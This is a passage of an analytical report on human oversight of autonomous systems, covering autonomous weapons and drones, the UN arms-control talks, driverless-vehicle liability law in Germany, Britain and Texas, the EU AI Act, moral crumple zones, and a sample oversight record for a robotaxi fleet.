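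The automation also worked as intended against real missiles. The Board judged that the Patriots certainly intercepted eight of the nine and probably intercepted the other. A rule requiring long deliberation over every target might have saved the aircraft but let missiles through. Working communications, narrower criteria and an unmistakable display of the firing mode would have helped the soldiers use their authority without slowing missile defence much.

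### Jamming, speed and the enemy's advantage

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence for automating the end of an attack. Small attack drones often lose their radio link as they approach a target, because of jamming or because hills and buildings block the signal. With terminal guidance, the operator chooses a target on the screen and onboard software steers the drone the rest of the way. In June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups, and that software could keep steering the drones after they lost the signal. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025) estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

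This is a strong argument for automatic guidance but a much weaker one for letting the drone choose its target, because the operator can select the target before the link fails, and the drone can break off if it loses sight of that target. Both sides also fly drones controlled through long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming does not affect, although the cable adds weight and limits range.

Russia's V2U drone appears to go further. Just Security reports that it may be able to find, select and attack targets without an operator, and cites Ukrainian intelligence, which called the drone autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025. Captured drones can show what their software can do, but they do not prove that a particular drone chose its own target in combat. The same difficulty arose over Libya, where a 2021 UN report described possible attacks by Turkish Kargu-2 drones without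 a data link. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer denies this.

The argument that humans decide too slowly is strongest for defence. A missile flying at a kilometre per second reaches a ship 50 seconds after the ship's radar detects it 50 kilometres away, and if 20 missiles arrive together, the crew has two and a half seconds for each. A drone searching for parked vehicles may stay in the air for half an hour. If its link works, it can usually wait 20 seconds for an operator's answer, so the need for automatic missile defence does not justify automatic attack. An attacking drone sometimes has to act quickly too, for example when a launcher is about to drive into a tunnel.

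Supporters of autonomy also argue that an enemy who removes people from these decisions will attack faster and with more drones than an army that keeps people involved. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that American policy has to take into account what adversaries are introducing. But this advantage depends on how accurate the weapons are. An opponent can use decoys to make a fast autonomous swarm waste its munitions or, as Gallego warns, attack the wrong people.

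The expected-harm rule helps to weigh these arguments. Suppose, using invented figures, that an autonomous weapon selects the wrong target 5% of the time. A person who must approve each attack stops 70% of those errors, but delay and jamming also prevent 20% of the correct attacks. In 100 attacks, human approval prevents 3.5 wrong strikes and loses 19 correct ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than about 5.4 times as harmful as a missed opportunity. If the target is a tank parked in reserve, the army can attack it later, and human approval is easy to justify. If the target is a missile about to hit a barracks, missing it may be as bad as hitting the wrong target. The law of war also forbids some attacks whatever their military benefit, so a favourable result from this calculation cannot by itself make an attack acceptable.

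### The Red Cross, governments and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross calls for new binding rules in *ICRC Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021). It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. It would restrict other autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration and situation of use, such as allowing them only where there are no civilians. It would also require that people can supervise these weapons and deactivate them in time. The proposal could allow a ship's missile defences to operate automatically while prohibiting a drone that hunts for soldiers, whereas Directive 3000.09 could permit both after the necessary approvals.

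More than 120 states support negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. China has backed a ban but defines the forbidden weapons so narrowly that few real designs would qualify. One of its criteria is that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts. Russia opposes new binding rules and considers existing law sufficient. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The United States supported that resolution but voted against the following year's resolution.

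The formal talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. This gives the states with the most advanced weapons a say in the rules, but it also lets any one of them block an agreement. Just Security traces the talks to 2013 and notes that the UN had set 2026 as its target for a binding instrument. In July 2026, the publication reported modest progress but no agreement on the main goals, partly because states still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is. The expert group's task was to draft elements of a possible instrument for the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Even with full agreement on that draft, governments would still have to negotiate and ratify a treaty before it could bind them.

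## Assigning responsibility and keeping records

Governments have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons, but several already have laws on who is responsible for a driverless vehicle. These laws affect safety as well as compensation, because a person or company that will be held responsible for a crash has a reason to prevent it, though this helps only if they are able to.

### Supervisors, operators and masters

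Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since July 2021. Each vehicle must have a *technical supervisor*, a person, usually working remotely, who can deactivate it or approve a manoeuvre. If a lorry blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, the car must stop, propose the manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. Even if the supervisor approves, the car must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people.

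The supervisor must also deactivate the vehicle when it signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers after it enters a minimal risk condition. These duties begin with a signal from the vehicle, and the supervisor doesn't have to watch the road continuously, so the supervisor will probably miss an error that the vehicle has not detected. The vehicle's keeper, normally the company running the service, must ensure that somebody performs the duties. The keeper is also liable for injuries whether or not anyone was at fault, and must insure the supervisor.

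Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. On some journeys, a *user in charge* sits where they could take over. This user cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but becomes responsible for the driving again if the car signals them to take over and a set period runs out. On journeys without a user in charge, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems. The Act also makes it an offence for these companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information.

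If the set period is too short, the user in charge can become legally responsible for the car before taking control of it. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took 25.7 seconds to resume control, though under no pressure to hurry. With a ten-second limit, that driver would have been legally responsible for more than 15 seconds before taking control.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has drafted the international code that Christensen and colleagues followed when they designed their holding manoeuvre. The code requires an override that works "at all times". It also requires the master, the person in charge of the ship, to approve the voyage plan and any change to it. An IMO working group agreed in 2023 that every autonomous ship needs a human master, who may be ashore.

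| | Germany | Britain | Autonomous ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can step in | Technical supervisor | User in charge, or a licensed operator if there is none | Master or remote operator |
| What they do | Release manoeuvres, deactivate the vehicle, contact passengers | The user takes over on request; the operator detects and handles problems | Override at any time, approve the voyage plan |
| Who answers for the automated driving | The keeper, who must also insure the supervisor | The company that obtained the vehicle's authorisation | The master remains responsible for the ship |
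| Status | In force since July 2021 | Passed in May 2024; the government plans full effect in the second half of 2027 | The IMO planned a voluntary code for May 2026 and a mandatory one in force from January 2032 |

The requirement that override be possible at all times applies to the ship's equipment. It doesn't ensure that the master, who may need several minutes, can use the override in time, and a master ashore can't use it at all if the link fails. German law is narrower but easier to check, because it lists when the supervisor has to act.

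### What the EU's AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, resist automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. According to Gaube and colleagues, Article 14 is meant to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

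None of this is binding yet, because an amending regulation postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* dates the amendment's entry into force to 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

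Even in 2028, Article 14 will not apply directly to most vehicles and aircraft. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, only a handful of the Act's provisions apply to products covered by certain sector laws, and Article 14 is not among them. These laws, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, include those on cars, lorries, motorcycles, farm vehicles, railways, marine equipment and drones. The Act excludes military systems entirely.

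The provisions that do apply include amendments to the sector laws. Under these amendments, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes further rules for those products. Article 14 can therefore affect robotaxis only after the Commission has written something like it into the vehicle-approval rules. Those rules already define a "remote intervention operator", who may help a fully automated vehicle but may not drive it.

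Under the EU AI Act, AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic counts as a stand-alone high-risk system. Software that controls traffic lights could therefore have to meet Article 14 from December 2027, while a robotaxi would not. The Act does not necessarily govern a vehicle that uses AI, so a buyer should ask which sector law does.

### Texas, Minneapolis and Washington

Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to run commercial driverless vehicles in Texas. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the new rules to cases in which robotaxis blocked first responders, but the legislature passed the underlying law in 2025, before a Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin.

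The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists the conditions for authorisation. A company must declare that its vehicles carry a recording device, can obey traffic law and can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. It must also give the state's public safety department a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicles. An authorisation costs nothing and does not expire. None of the six required declarations covers remote staff, so a company doesn't have to state how many it has or how fast they answer.

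The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) says that the driving system is legally the vehicle's operator while it is engaged, and that no licensed human driver is necessary. Any traffic citation goes to the holder of the authorisation. If a remote worker wrongly told a car that a school bus had switched off its signals, the company would get the ticket. This gives the company a reason to improve its questions and training, although a fine for one traffic offence is small for a large company.

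TxDMV can restrict or revoke an authorisation if a vehicle is unsafe and has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. It must first notify the company and allow a reasonable time to correct the fault. If the fault remains, the company has ten days to request a review of the penalty, and TxDMV has up to ten more to decide before the penalty takes effect. By contrast, TxDMV can suspend an authorisation immediately if the company ignores a request for updated documents. Police can act against a vehicle on the road, but TxDMV has no equally quick way to stop a dangerous fleet. TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced an online process for the public to report serious dangers.

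MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) describes a Minneapolis ordinance that would have required a human safety monitor in every driverless rideshare vehicle from October 2027. The monitor would have needed a driving licence and would have earned at least the minimum wage. Supporters argued mainly that robotaxis could put thousands of rideshare drivers out of work, but they also cited safety. A spokesperson for Mayor Jacob Frey called the ordinance "a back door ban". It was unclear whether a city had the legal power to make such a rule.

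Frey vetoed it. On 15 October, seven council members voted to override the veto, two fewer than needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Supporters said they would try again. Neighbouring St Paul has asked its planning commission to study the subject.

An ordinance written to protect jobs can do so without making anyone safer. In a car that rarely makes a serious error, a human monitor's needless overrides could cancel the safety benefit of monitoring. A monitor might still help with things the software does badly, such as talking to a police officer or moving a blocked car out of the way.

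The federal government is moving in the other direction. On 30 July, regulators allowed Zoox to charge for rides in vehicles without steering wheels once it has state and local approval, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of them over two years. NHTSA had also proposed allowing robotaxis without brake pedals. The White House received a proposed change to the federal brake standard for review on 6 May, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). In September, Tesla launched its Cybercab in Austin. Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026) reports that passengers cannot control it in an emergency.

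Passengers in a robotaxi seldom have time to prevent a crash, so removing the steering wheel may make little difference to how many crashes they prevent. It matters more once the car has stopped in the wrong place. Without a wheel and pedals, the police officer in Austin could not have driven the Waymo off the road and would have needed another method, such as a command that makes the car creep forward or a quick way to push it. The emergency plans that Texas requires should therefore be more detailed for vehicles without these controls. A human monitor of the kind Minneapolis wanted could not have driven such a car, and could at most have pressed a stop button.

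### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the system's reputation and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

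One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed that a command to close a valve had gone through, but not whether the valve had closed. It was stuck open. The operators misread the situation and received much of the blame, although the people who designed the panel had given them a misleading signal.

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe led to the best-known criminal case over who is responsible for an autonomous system's error. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and in 2020 they charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of the victim's family soon after the crash.

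The driver and Uber were both at fault, and federal investigators had criticized Uber's supervision, but only the driver was convicted of a crime. This fits Elish's theory that blame falls on the person nearest the machine. However, the theory describes someone who could barely influence the outcome, and an attentive driver might have had time to brake.

In 2025 a Miami jury assigned responsibility for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which assists the driver but doesn't replace them. It found the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic control company of negligent homicide over the Überlingen collision. The controller never stood trial because a man who had lost his family in the collision had murdered him.

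These cases suggest that the result depends on the type of proceeding and on whom prosecutors choose to charge. But there are too few of them to establish how courts usually decide, and neither the Miami driver nor the Zurich controller was a safety driver. A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage, while a criminal court has to find that a particular defendant committed an offence. That may be easier to prove against someone filmed looking at a phone than against a company that spread its decisions among many people.

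That difficulty is also the best argument for naming a responsible person. If nobody approved the staffing plan, each manager can plausibly blame another. A named person who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to question it and to refuse it. Gaube and colleagues found a small example when they documented how an organisation oversaw its hiring software. It had formally designated two overseers, and writing down their roles revealed that responsibility could end up with neither of them.

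Gaube and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight can help decide which person to name as responsible. The person needs relevant information, the ability to notice it and interpret it correctly, the authority and skill to act, and an intervention that can work in the time available. A remote worker with a blurred picture and a few seconds to answer doesn't meet these conditions. The executive who decided that one worker would cover 40 cars had weeks to think and could have decided otherwise, so naming the executive assigns responsibility to someone who had control. Naming only the worker creates a crumple zone, because the worker takes the blame for a failure they could do little to prevent.

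The worker should still bear some responsibility. Someone who ignores a clear picture of a school bus with its lights flashing has done the job badly, even if the company also failed. The company needs records that show whether the worker ignored the picture or never received it.

### What companies will not disclose

Seven companies gave Senator Edward J. Markey a good deal of information about their remote staff, but all declined to disclose how often those staff help the vehicles. His office reports the refusals without giving the companies' reasons. The companies may want to keep the figure from competitors, who could use it to judge how mature the software is. They may also fear that the public would treat every request for help as a near miss.

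The senator's office argues that frequent help from remote staff would undermine the companies' claims that their cars drive themselves. It is most critical of Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely. It also found that about half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. No federal standard covers remote staff's qualifications or response times, so each company sets its own.

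The intervention rate would be useful to regulators, but it can mislead them if they see it alone. In an invented example, one company's cars make ten requests per 1,000 miles, staff answer one in 200 wrongly, and the software rejects 90% of the wrong answers. A second company's cars make only two requests per 1,000 miles, but staff answer one in 50 wrongly and the software rejects 10% of the wrong answers. The second company has the lower intervention rate, but about seven times as many wrong answers per mile get past its software.

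| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per 1,000 miles | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong answers per million miles | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong answers the car acts on, per million miles | 5 | 36 |

The second company looks five times more autonomous, but its cars act on wrong answers about seven times as often. If regulators published only the first row, companies would have a reason to program their cars to ask for help less often, including when the cars need it. California had a similar problem with the reports it required on how often test drivers took control. Companies tested on different roads and used their own judgment about which takeovers to count, so the totals were a poor way to compare them.

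A regulator should therefore collect all three rows, with one definition of a request and separate figures for different types of question. If secrecy is a concern, companies could report the details confidentially and publish a summary. German law already allows something similar. The keeper of a driverless vehicle must store data on network delay, the supervisor's interventions and the manoeuvres the supervisor approves, and the federal motor transport authority can demand these data.

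Regulators also depend on companies to report honestly. In 2024 Cruise admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report about the San Francisco crash. The report left out that the company's car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000.

### A one-page record for a robotaxi fleet

Gaube and colleagues' framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, and includes a three-part template for documenting oversight. The first part describes the task, the AI system and its known weaknesses, and the people and organisation around it. The second describes who oversees the system in real time, who looks for patterns and who enforces legal duties. The third sets out how each of them monitors, assesses risk, decides and intervenes.

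The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in exposed gaps, such as the unclear division of responsibility between the two overseers of the hiring software. The trials don't show that the template prevents accidents, and none involved road vehicles.

The record below is for an invented fleet of 1,000 robotaxis in one mapped city, with 24 remote staff in the busiest hour. The software's known weaknesses are dark traffic lights, school buses and flooded streets. The limits in the record are examples, and a real company would have to set its own from test results.

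| | Real time | Patterns | Legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who monitors** | Remote staff answer requests; a shift leader watches the whole fleet | Safety engineers | A compliance officer who reports to the board |
| **On what information** | Live video, the car's question, waiting times and the number of requests | Logs, results of planted-fault tests, replays of wrong answers, stops of two minutes or more | Crash reports, citations, complaints from police and schools |
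| **Who can intervene, and how** | Staff can keep a stopped car waiting; the shift leader can halt new trips or clear an area | The head of safety can withdraw a software version or restrict where cars drive | The compliance officer can suspend service in the city |
| **Within what time** | 95% of answers within 12 seconds, after which the car uses its fallback; five minutes for the shift leader | The same day after a dangerous error, otherwise at a weekly review | 24 hours after a serious injury or a repeated violation |
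| **What triggers a change** | More than 600 requests in ten minutes | Staff catch fewer than 80% of planted faults, or the car acts on a wrong answer that could have injured someone | A second violation of the same kind, or a condition of the permit that the company no longer meets |

The limit of 600 requests is based on staffing. At 20 seconds each, 600 requests would keep the 24 staff busy 83% of the time, so the shift leader would have to act before a long queue formed. The 80% limit is less exact, because a catch rate based on a few dozen tests could fall below it by chance. The engineers should run more tests after one low result, and change the display, the training or the question if the rate stays low.

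For each power to intervene, the record should name a responsible person and a deputy on every shift. If the head of safety is asleep when a new software version starts passing school buses, the deputy must be able to withdraw it without waking anyone. The record should also state that managers will not penalise a reasonable decision to stop the service. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting an AI system's output quickly, and a shift leader whose bonus depends on completed trips has a similar reason to delay stopping the service.

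A company can check the record by applying it to a past incident. In the Austin school-bus case, the car acted on a wrong answer that could have injured a child. Under this record, the head of safety would have had to act the same day, for example by making every car wait beside a school bus until its own sensors showed that the signals had ended. If the company had counted only injuries, nothing would have triggered a change, because nobody was hurt.

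The page describes only how oversight is supposed to work, so the company also needs a log of what people did. For each request, the log should hold the images the worker saw, when they arrived, the exact question, the answer and what the car did next. Investigators could then tell whether the worker misread a clear picture or answered from an old one. The log should also include decisions not to intervene. If a shift leader sees 700 requests in ten minutes and keeps the service running, a one-line reason written at the time is better evidence than an explanation given after a crash.

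The company should revise the page before it changes the software, the service area or the staffing. Texas allows 30 days to report a material change in the information behind an authorisation, so a fleet could drive for weeks under an outdated plan before the company has to report the change. Some cells may be hard to fill in honestly. Before the Tempe crash, Uber could have listed its videos of safety drivers as information, but it would have had almost nothing to enter for who monitored them.
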